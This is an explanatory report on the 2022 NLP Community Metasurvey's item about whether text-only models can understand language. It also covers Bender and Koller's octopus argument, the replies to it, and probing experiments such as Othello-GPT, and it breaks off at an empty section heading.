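# The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey on whether text-only models can understand language, and the debate since

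## What the 2022 survey asked and how researchers answered

The NLP Community Metasurvey was an opinion survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds programs to read and write human language. Eleven researchers, most of them at New York University and the University of Washington, ran it in May and June 2022. They asked their colleagues whether they agreed with 32 disputed statements on topics ranging from the carbon footprint of large models to the influence of private firms. One statement was that a model trained only on text could understand language. Among respondents who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) first reported the results in the preprint *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* that August. The peer-reviewed version (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) came out the following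 July in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society.

A language model learns to predict missing or next words in text. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes training in which the network predicts a hidden part of a sentence. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right word a little more probable. After enough rounds, the model can also write by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text. A text-only model trains only on text, so it may process millions of sentences about cats without a single picture of one. A multimodal model also trains on other data, such as images, sound or sensor readings, so the word "cat" can appear next to a photograph.

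The best-known large language models in mid-2022 were OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion. ChatGPT did not come out until that November, so the respondents were judging a technology that they knew from papers and experiments and that most of the public had not yet used.

### The wording

Statement Q4-1 reads, "Some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ..." Nearly every qualification in it makes it easier to agree with.

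The word "some" weakens Q4-1 the most, because a single model would make the statement true, and that model need not exist yet. On a literal reading, the roughly half of respondents who disagreed were making the sweeping claim that no text-only model of any size could understand language in any non-trivial sense. The phrase "given enough data and computational resources" sets aside cost, and perhaps even the amount of text in the world. It also sets no limit on when those resources might exist. Another statement in the survey, on whether bigger versions of existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in NLP, allowed only the resources that could come to exist this century.

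"Could" makes the statement about possibility, so a researcher who thought that GPT-3 understood nothing could agree without contradiction. "Non-trivial" excludes the weakest senses of "understand", such as that in which a pocket calculator understands a plus sign, but it doesn't specify how much more a model would need.

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined because they thought any definition would risk begging the question or imposing a meaning that some respondents would reject. They told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community *should* use the word. Many complained in the comment boxes that this made the questions harder, though only 3% to 5% marked any given question on understanding as ill-posed. As a result, each answer combines a belief about models with a preference about how to use the word. Two researchers could agree on everything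 a model will ever be able to do and still answer differently, because one of them reserves "understand" for creatures with bodies or intentions.

Both respondents and later readers may also have misread the item. The paper's charts shorten Q4-1 to "LMs understand language", dropping "some", "could" and "non-trivial". Respondents saw only the full statement, but a reader can easily mistake the short title for the question and the 51% for a verdict on GPT-3. Michael and colleagues also warn that people probably answered fairly quickly and may have replaced hard questions with easier ones. Here the obvious easier question is "do today's models understand?", and some of the 49% may have been saying no to that.

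### Who answered, and on what scale

The survey targeted everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in ACL venues in the previous three years, a group of 6,323 people by Michael and colleagues' count. To reach them, the team posted on Twitter, wrote to the ACL's membership list, handed out flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin and sent personal invitations to 568 prolific authors. They promised a $10 donation to charity for each completed survey.

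Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to the target group, about 5% of its 6,323 members. The authors restricted every published result to those 327, so the 51% excludes the other 153 respondents. Accounts of the survey often get this wrong. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the split as one among 480 respondents, and The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree and where they don't* applies the 5% figure to all 480.

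Respondents could choose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". The scale had no midpoint because the team wanted people to decide which side they were on, and the instructions told anyone with even a slight leaning to choose one of the "weakly" answers. Those who could not place themselves could say that the question was ill-posed or that they knew too little, or they could decline to answer. The percentages exclude these people, who made up less than 20% of the 327 respondents on every statement. The 51% who agreed are therefore a share of somewhere between 262 and 327 people, or roughly 134 to 167 respondents. An unknown number of them leaned only slightly towards agreeing, and the authors ask readers to bear that in mind.

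After each group of statements, respondents guessed what share of the target group would agree with each statement, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The Metasurvey is named for these guesses. The authors averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges to get the predicted agreement for each statement.

### The answers

The survey also included two statements related to Q4-1. One was the same statement about a multimodal model, with access to images or to data from sensors and actuators. The other was that text-only tests could, in principle, measure how far a model understands language.

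| Statement | Agreed | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Some text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Some multimodal model could understand language | 67% | 60% |
| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |

Agreement rose from 51% for text-only models to 67% for multimodal ones. If everyone who granted understanding to a text-only model also granted it to a multimodal one, which seems a safe assumption, then only about a third of those who disagreed (about 16 of 49 percentage points) did so because the model had nothing but text. The other 33 points came from people who would not grant understanding to a multimodal model either. This calculation is not in the paper.

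The 36% is harder to interpret. At least some respondents must have thought that a model could learn to understand from text but that no text-only test could show that it had, which is how Michael and colleagues read the result. These beliefs are consistent, because even if models can learn to understand, a model could also pass any written test without understanding.

They also read the close match between 51% and the predicted 49% as a sign that the community knew the issue was controversial. That is plausible, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, as the authors note, and on an evenly split question such a guess is close to right. Across all 32 statements, the average prediction stayed between 35% and 73%, while actual agreement ran from 17% to 89%. In the preprint, the 5% of respondents who were completely confident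 in their predictions had the largest average error of any group.

Agreement with Q4-1 differed sharply by gender and region. 58% of men agreed, compared with 37% of women, and 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. The regional gap was nearly twice the difference that adding images and sensors made. The paper does not explain either gap. Women were also more likely than men (65% against 42%) to say that some important applications will need explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax or graphs of meaning, so the difference over understanding may be part of a wider disagreement about how to do NLP.

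Other answers are consistent with this. Michael and colleagues computed rank correlations, which run from −1 (people who rank high on one question rank low on the other) through 0 (no relation) to +1. Agreement with Q4-1 correlated at +0.42 with the belief that recent large models are significant steps towards artificial general intelligence, another term that the survey left undefined. It correlated at −0.38 with the belief that linguistic structure is necessary, and at −0.35 with the complaint that the field focuses too much on scale. The researchers see a rough division between two positions, which they call "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist". They are right to be cautious about it, because all the correlations are weak to moderate, and although this division was the single pattern that best summarised everyone's answers and backgrounds, it accounted for 11.7% of the variation. Believing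 that a text-only model could understand language also did not imply believing that scale solves everything, since only 17% agreed that bigger versions of existing techniques would suffice for practically any important problem.

### How firm the 51% is

The survey paper shows confidence intervals in its charts but gives no margin of error for this item. The two calculations below are this report's own, based on the paper's published figures.

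The first is sampling error. If the respondents were a random draw from the target group, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / *n*). That is 5.4 percentage points with *n* = 327 and 6.1 with *n* = 262, the smallest possible base. With the larger margin, true agreement could lie anywhere from about 45% to 57%.

But the respondents were not a random sample. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) counts recruitment through social media or personal networks as nonprobability sampling, which means that each person's chance of being included is unknown. Under AAPOR's current disclosure rules, *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), pollsters may report a precision figure for such a sample only if they describe the model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. The figure of 5 to 6 points assumes random sampling, so it is best read as the uncertainty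 that would remain if the sample had no bias.

The sample's plainest bias was geographical. The United States supplied 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while Asia and the Pacific supplied 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Among American respondents, 61% agreed, so for the total to be 51%, about 37.3% of everyone else must have agreed. Reducing the American share to 35% gives 0.35 × 61 + 0.65 × 37.3, or about 46% agreement, which would make "no" the narrow majority.

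This assumes that answers from outside the United States keep the same average when their share grows, which may not be true. Only 31% of Europeans agreed, so the rate among respondents from the remaining countries must have been above 37%. A sample with the right share of researchers from Asia could therefore come out somewhat above 46%, if the few who answered were typical of the rest. Michael and colleagues considered corrections of this kind but decided against them because ACL membership is only a proxy for the target group, they had too few answers from Asia to learn much from, and giving those answers more weight could amplify whatever made the respondents unusual. Those are good reasons not to replace 51% with 46%, but the 51% is still not precise to the last point. The survey supports the conclusion that about half agreed, but doesn't establish whether they were a majority.

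The size of the survey's bias towards Twitter users is unknown. Some 37% of respondents heard about the survey on Twitter, and more than 75% used the site to follow or discuss NLP, but the authors don't know how many of the 6,323 did the same. They argue that much of the field's public debate took place on Twitter, so a sample tilted towards its users can still be used to learn about that debate. This is a fair point, but it only supports using the survey to learn what the more talkative or attentive researchers believed, not what researchers as a whole believed.

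The format may also have pushed respondents slightly towards agreeing. Everyone saw Q4-1 in its affirmative form, and according to AAPOR's guidance, people tend to say "agree", partly to please an interviewer. An online form has no interviewer, so the effect was probably small, but the split was so even that a small effect is enough to change which side had more support. The team considered showing half the respondents a negated version but dropped the idea because it would complicate the analysis. They also wanted their statements to point to existing camps, which affects what the answers mean.

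In their discussion, they suggest reading the answers as something between sincere belief and signalling. Respondents may agree with a statement because they think it is true, because they think it needs saying against the received wisdom, or because they identify with the side that holds it. On Q4-1 the sides were easy to recognise. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and Julian Michael, the survey's first author, had published a critique of their argument that year. Many respondents would have known Bender and Koller's paper, and some probably answered according to whether they sided with it.

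## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, published their argument in the 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The best-known language models then were Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, and researchers had begun to write that such models "understand" or "comprehend" text. Bender and Koller thought this confused linguistic form with meaning. They argued that a model trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They based this conclusion on what the training data contain, so they meant it to apply to models of any design or size.

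### Form, meaning and intent

Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning connects form to something outside language. People speak for a purpose, such as informing someone, getting them to do something or being sociable, which Bender and Koller call the communicative intent. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents, meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. For example, one pair joins "Open the window!" to a speaker's wish that the listener open a certain window. Understanding is the process of recovering i from e.

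The same words can serve many intents, so a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays constant across all contexts of use. Listeners start from s and use what they know about the situation and the speaker to work out the intent i. In one of the paper's examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". A listener who knows English can tell that this refers to the French emperor, but has to guess that the photographer wants the pose with a hand inside the coat. C also connects expressions to something outside language, because a conventional meaning must have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world.

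Both relations therefore link language to something outside it, and a text-only training set supplies only the language. Bender and Koller conclude that such a training set contains too little signal to learn either M or C. More text would not help, since it would only add more language. They borrow an illustration from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad: nobody can learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition is also in Chinese.

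They also appeal to how children learn. In the studies they cite, Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker but not after watching Mandarin television. Television has pictures, so these findings are evidence against learning from passive exposure in general more than against learning from text in particular. That fits a definition of meaning based on intents, and it may partly explain why many respondents in 2022 did not agree that even a multimodal model could understand language. The findings are weaker evidence about a machine that reads far more words than any child hears.

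### The octopus

The paper is best known for a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't visit or observe the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. It learns to predict with great accuracy how B will reply to A. One day O, feeling lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

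O can keep up small talk because A and B used to exchange trivial notes about their days, and new ones in B's style only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for B's experiences and suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about similar things, so O sends that. A may well accept the reply, because she assumes that a person wrote it and works out a meaning for it herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has no idea what she means. Helping her would require matching words to real sticks and bears, as well as some creative thinking. If A survived, she would now see through the deception.

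The story differs from the philosopher John Searle's older Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rule books. Searle assumed the answers would be flawless but denied that any understanding lay behind them. Bender and Koller instead predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" of its behaviour. This prediction makes their position more interesting to engineers and easier to attack.

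"Climbing towards NLU" reports a test of GPT-2 on the paper's bear scenario, in which a speaker called A is attacked by a bear and has only sticks for defence. The prompt ended as a survivalist began to give advice. In one completion, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and in another it was to strap the sticks to one's chest. The model had learned which words appear with "bear" and "sticks", but none of its answers would have helped A.

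### Java code and unpaired photographs

Two narrower thought experiments remove the need for creative thinking and focus only on learning what expressions mean. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never sees a program run or any sample inputs and outputs. It must then execute a program and give the correct output. In the second, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with no information connecting the two. It must then answer questions about a picture, such as how many of the dogs in it are jumping.

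Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and "patently unfair", and say they are meant to be. Someone who knows what Java means can run Java, and someone who knows English can answer questions about a picture. In their view, the tests are impossible for a model because of what its training data leave out.

Bender and Koller concede that a model could learn some aspects of meaning from data that contain more than form. Reading-comprehension datasets, for example, include labels for how one piece of text relates to another. Pairing text with photographs could also help, to the extent that the photographs carry information about intents. Colleagues pointed out that real Java code includes unit tests, short checks in which a programmer states what output a function should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these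 tests, but only if its developers equipped it to identify and interpret them. The learner would then have partial grounding as well as form.

The condition that someone must point out the unit tests is hard to defend. Julian Michael, later the survey's first author, replied in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) that nobody has to do so. A line of Java that begins `assertEquals(f(x), ` nearly always continues with the value of f(x), so a model predicting the next word already faces the problem of running f. The text contains information about execution, and the ordinary training task rewards the model for using it. If that counts as grounding, a realistic collection of code contains more than form.

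### What assertions can and cannot teach

Whether unit tests contain enough information is a mathematical question, which Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues partially answered in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They imagined a learner with access to something better than any corpus, an oracle that reports whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. The learner may ask the oracle a finite number of questions and must then assign each expression a representation. To succeed, it must produce representations that always reveal whether two expressions are equal in a given context, without further questions.

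This is possible in a language of simple sums, where the expression `2+6` has the value 8 wherever it appears. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals `2+6`, and stops at the first match (say, `8`). It then stores that string's position in the list. By the same procedure, `4+4` gets the same number and `9` gets a different one. The method works for every language in which each expression has the same value in all contexts, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. The learner correctly identifies which expressions are equal but gets no information about what eight is.

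A learner that asks whether expressions are equivalent can fail when their values depend on context. Suppose every program in a family uses a hidden constant M, which is either a whole number or infinity. Each program picks a number n and prints whether n < M. The learner has to work out when the expression `n < M` is equivalent to `True`. If it asks about values of n up to 1,000 and the answer is always "equal", M might be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. The answers are the same in both cases, so the learner's representations are too, yet the program with n = 1,001 prints "True" if M is infinite and "False" if M is 1,001. However many questions the learner asks before it stops, its representations will be wrong for some value of M.

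Merrill and colleagues think this result strengthens Bender and Koller's case. They expect natural language to be, if anything, harder than code, but their proof does not cover it. The result supports the case less than it appears to, because their definition of success allows no mistakes, even on numbers of unlimited size. A footnote in the paper implies that if n never exceeded a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would determine M as precisely as needed. With no limit on n, watching the programs run would not help, since each run gives the same information as one question to the oracle. A learner given real inputs and outputs, which the Java thought experiment withholds, would therefore face the same limit. The theorem is at least as much about the limits of finite evidence as about the difference between form and meaning.

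### When the test is only text

Michael's main objection was that the octopus only has to send messages, not pick up coconuts. If the test consists of producing text, and the learner has unlimited examples of B's text, it is unclear why learning the function that describes B's replies should be impossible in principle. People may connect their words to the world in their heads, but only their chosen words travel over the cable, and a learner can study those choices. The prediction that the octopus will fail is also very hard to refute, because it is only that the learner will eventually fail *some* test, which no list of passed tests can rule out.

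Michael thought the GPT-2 experiments were unfair for a different reason. O has practised replying as B would, which is what the test requires. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a web page that opens with someone shouting about a bear may well continue as a bad adventure story. A ridiculous continuation might therefore be a good answer to the task GPT-2 was trained on. Michael calls such prompts "out-of-task", and argues that a model may have an ability that the prompt doesn't elicit. This explains some of the bear stories, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 could have given useful advice.

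Arithmetic gave the clearest result. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals" and got seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They wrote that such problems were beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". Their claim about all pure LMs was wrong. Michael reports that in the same year the blogger Gwern Branwen gave their arithmetic prompts to GPT-3, a larger model of the same kind, and it answered correctly. By 2022 the largest language models were solving complex quantitative problems.

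The main thesis can survive this mistake. Text is full of sums with their answers, which work much like unit tests, so Bender and Koller could have included arithmetic among their concessions. But they had attributed GPT-2's failure on the bear prompts to its not knowing what the sentences meant, and had offered arithmetic as a second case of the same kind. If failure is evidence that a model lacks meaning, success must be at least some evidence that it has it. Michael is also wary of reading too much into success. Branwen got reasonable bear advice from GPT-3 too, but only after some coaxing, and its training data almost certainly contained similar advice.

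In Michael's best argument, O is still under water and has worked out from A and B's messages where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those scales are. O then comes ashore, and A demonstrates just the ends of each scale. O can now use "lavender" correctly without ever having seen anyone apply the word to an object. Michael says O learned the word's meaning "partly underwater, and partly on land". On this view, text can supply most of the structure of meaning, and the learner needs only a little information from outside it. Bender agreed in the conference chat that such information, combined with the patterns in language, could take a learner "a long ways". Whether O already had a non-trivial understanding under water depends on what one means by "understanding".

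### Whether meaning needs contact with the world

Other critics disputed the definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that most words do not get their meaning from reference, the link between a word and the thing it picks out. "Justice" has no object to refer to. "Postage stamp" does, but a stamp could be made of glass, exist only online or be larger than a house, and people would still recognise it as a stamp because of its connection with paying, letters and delivery. According to this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. A model that assigns a high probability to people fixing stamps to letters for delivery has therefore acquired part of the meaning of "stamp". On this account, text can teach such relations because human concepts shaped it, much as one can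 work out a theory of gravity from the moon's motion because gravity produced that motion.

The theory seems right to give O some real knowledge of coconuts but not of what they look like. It only partly answers Bender and Koller, however. Piantadosi and Hill describe them as assuming that reference determines meaning, but the 2020 definition uses communicative intents, which can concern bank accounts or a purely hypothetical world, so it also covers an intent to talk about justice. The two sides actually disagree about whether relations among a system's internal states can *be* meaning. Bender and Koller had already argued that they can't, because such states lack an interpretation in terms of anything outside the system.

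A second reply accepts that meaning involves reference but denies that a speaker needs contact with the thing referred to. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely says that he proved arithmetic incomplete (Gödel did). When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though he knows nothing substantial and true about him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, "Peano" would refer to nobody. Luke's word refers because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. On this externalist view, a word's history can fix its reference regardless of what is in the speaker's head. The strings in a model's training data have such histories too, so the model's words may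 inherit their referents. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled the matter, since it depends on whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant sense.

Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion is compatible with Bender and Koller's. They note that they ask whether a model's words have referents, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the connection between words and referents. In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, the octopus O's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though O could not pick one out of a pile of objects.

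Recent work has narrowed the disagreement further without ending it. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) defend a view close to Bender and Koller's in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, which compares how people and models arrive at claims about the world. People can draw on direct experience as well as texts. A model has only text that people have already connected to the world, and people then interpret what it produces. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models get round the problem of grounding without solving it, and warn against attributing any understanding to models. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, traces nearly the same chain, from the world to human practice, then to language, training data and a model's parameters. Rhee also denies that this gives a model human understanding, but argues that it may give it a derivative form of reference. The two accounts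 agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over whether a connection to the world that depends on people counts as grounding.

Neither inherited reference nor conceptual role gives a model the communicative intent that the 2020 definition requires. Even *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) grants that chatbots probably have none. One reason is that the reward models used in training track the combined preferences of paid raters, not the attitudes of the person in the conversation. Anyone who still holds that the output is meaningful has to reject the claim that meaningful language requires a speaker with intentions, which is an essential part of Bender and Koller's argument.

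### Stochastic parrots

Most people who know the argument know it by the slogan "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), which comes from a later paper. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". The passage comes in a subsection on why people find machine-written text coherent, which argues that readers supply the intent themselves, as A does on her island.

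Most of the paper is about other harms. It covers the energy and money that large models use, and points out that the communities most exposed to climate change are among the least likely to benefit from them. It argues that text from the internet over-represents dominant and often prejudiced views, and that developers collect more of it than they can document. It also warns that extremists could use models to fill recruitment message boards, and that mistranslations can read fluently. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". These concerns do not depend on the octopus argument, because a model that understood language could still waste energy or repeat a slur.

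The 2021 paper makes a stronger claim about meaning than the 2020 paper. In the 2020 paper, O is hyper-intelligent and generalises across words, and Bender and Koller allowed that BERT had probably learned "something about meaning". The 2021 paper's parrot, which stitches phrases together haphazardly, sounds much simpler. Bender and colleagues also state that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so.

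*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) observes that people often apply the label to models that differ substantially from those of 2021. It distinguishes a strong version of the idea, in which statistics about which words occur together and other surface patterns ultimately explain everything a model does. This version is a claim about how a model works, not a definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill had argued that researchers cannot settle such a claim from a model's training data or design and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

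## Experiments on what models learn from text

A text-only model could predict words well by storing which words tend to follow which, or by working out something about the situation the text describes. Its output may look much the same either way, so researchers began examining the calculations inside models. The best-known experiment of this kind appeared in October 2022, four months after the survey closed, and used a board game.

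### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word in the text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural. Researchers train the probe on examples with known answers and then test it on new ones. If it does well, the activations contain information about the property.

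Recovering a property from a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model computed the property, because the probe may have done so itself. A list of chess moves determines where every piece stands, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the board from activations that only recorded the moves. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by running the same probe on an untrained network. The simplest common kind, a linear probe, can only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

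Even if the model did compute the property, it may not use it to produce its output. Researchers test whether it does with interventions. They change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, let the model finish its computation, and check whether the output changes to match.

### A board the model never saw

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so a player needs to know the current state of the board to tell which moves are legal.

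Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3". The model's vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square where a player can put a disc, but the training data did not indicate that these were squares, which ones were neighbours or that discs had colours. In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another model trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible still had an error rate of 0.02%.

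They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe, a small neural network, misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified more than 25% when applied to an untrained model.

The researchers adjusted the model's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer because the model otherwise partly restored the original board. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is more impressive because legal play could never produce those altered boards, so no training game could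 have led to them.

Linear probes had done badly, with errors of at least 20%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model stored the board in a more complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Whether a disc is black depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, can't easily combine the two. Linear probes trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" were right up to 99.6% of the time. The researchers could also change the model's record of who owned a disc by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello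 World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy.

These experiments are strong evidence against the version of the stochastic-parrot idea in which surface patterns explain everything a model does, but weaker evidence that a model can learn meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. Othello moves don't express communicative intents, and in the experiments with trained probes, the researchers supplied the link between activations and real squares by labelling the squares. Those labels served the same purpose as the colours that A showed Michael's octopus on land. An Othello board is also much easier to reconstruct than the world, because the moves completely determine the board, while ordinary text leaves out most of a situation and is sometimes false.

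### Many local rules

The model, which researchers call Othello-GPT, seems to update its internal board using a large collection of narrow rules, whereas a person learns a single rule for trapping discs and applies it anywhere. One of the model's neurons, for example, becomes active if a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the model towards recording B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule covers only part of one row, and it can be wrong.

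Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for such rules systematically by trying to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one layer, trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They also switched off neurons linked to particular patterns that make a move legal. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore affect the model's moves, but most of the time something else keeps the move's probability from falling that far.

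Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of more than one mechanism. Late in the game, the model often settled on the legal moves before the layer where a probe could read the whole board correctly. Yet editing the model's internal representation of the board changed its late-game predictions as expected.

The local rules are compatible with an internal board, since the model could use them to build it. But they make the board less like a person's knowledge of the game, and a collection of approximate rules is likely to have gaps. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The earlier error rate of 0.01% counted only the model's top prediction, so the two results are consistent.

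### Programs and photographs

The closest experiment to Bender and Koller's Java test used a much simpler programming language, with commands for moving a robot around a grid. In *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a model on about a million random programs. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks. A probe could also extract the robot's changing state from the model's activations as the model wrote a program, although the training text never showed the states between the start and the finish.

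To check that the probe wasn't running the programs itself, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, so that "turn right" might mean "turn left", and trained new probes to read the robot's situation under the altered meanings. If the probes had been running the programs, the new ones should have done just as well. They did worse, so the model's activations fit the real meanings better than the invented ones.

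But every program in the training text followed several examples of grids before and after the program ran. The Java test rules out such input-output examples, and Bender and Koller accept that they may provide partial grounding. The study therefore doesn't refute their claim about pure form. It does support Michael's reply that nobody needs to teach a model how to interpret such examples, because Jin and Rinard's model learned to use them through ordinary next-word prediction.

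For the photograph test, Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tried to match images to words without any image-text pairs. Their method relies on the fact that cats resemble dogs more than lorries both in photographs and in text. An image model gives a distance *d* between every two categories of picture, and a language model gives a distance *t* between every two words. In its simplest form, the task is to find the assignment π of pictures to words that minimises

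Σ (*d*ᵢⱼ − *t*π(ᵢ)π(ⱼ))²

over all pairs of categories *i* and *j*. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 assignments. Across four datasets, the researchers found many sets of categories for which the best assignment was largely or entirely correct.

This is a problem for the claim that nothing connects unpaired text and photographs. If both reflect the same world, their similar structure is a connection. But the experiment was much easier than the original test. In the main trials, the pictures were already sorted into categories, the researchers knew that the words covered the same categories, and they looked for sets that were likely to match. Matching "dog" to a group of dog photographs is also much easier than counting how many dogs in a new picture are jumping.

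### Places, dates and reasoning in ordinary text

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied Meta's Llama 2 models, which were trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the predictions had an R² of about 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes could also estimate when historical figures died and when news stories appeared.

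Text about cities often mentions their neighbours, countries and climates, so it contains a lot of geographical information. The probes show that the models organise some of this information roughly like a map, which fits Piantadosi and Hill's view that models can learn the relations between concepts from text. The probes don't show that a model uses this map to answer questions about travel, and Gurnee and Tegmark tested for causal use much less thoroughly than the Othello researchers did.

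Later work traced how models use facts in specific answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025), Anthropic researchers used a method called circuit tracing to examine Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They first trained a more interpretable substitute for parts of the network, made up of millions of "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then followed how active features affected one another and the next word.

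When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step, even though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Alongside this reasoning, the model also used a more direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin". The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model had also been trained further as an assistant, so the experiment isn't a clean test of what a model can learn from text prediction alone.

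Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review studies of this kind in *Understanding Large Language Models* and conclude that language models contain circuits for multi-step symbolic reasoning. They also describe a failure that may come from learning about the world through language. In a classic psychology test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. GPT-3.5 correctly identified this belief, but often failed when the story made the bag transparent. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared if the story explained what transparency allowed the person to see. This suggests that the models could reason about beliefs but did not reliably infer that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag, which people know from experience.

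### The taxi model's map of Manhattan

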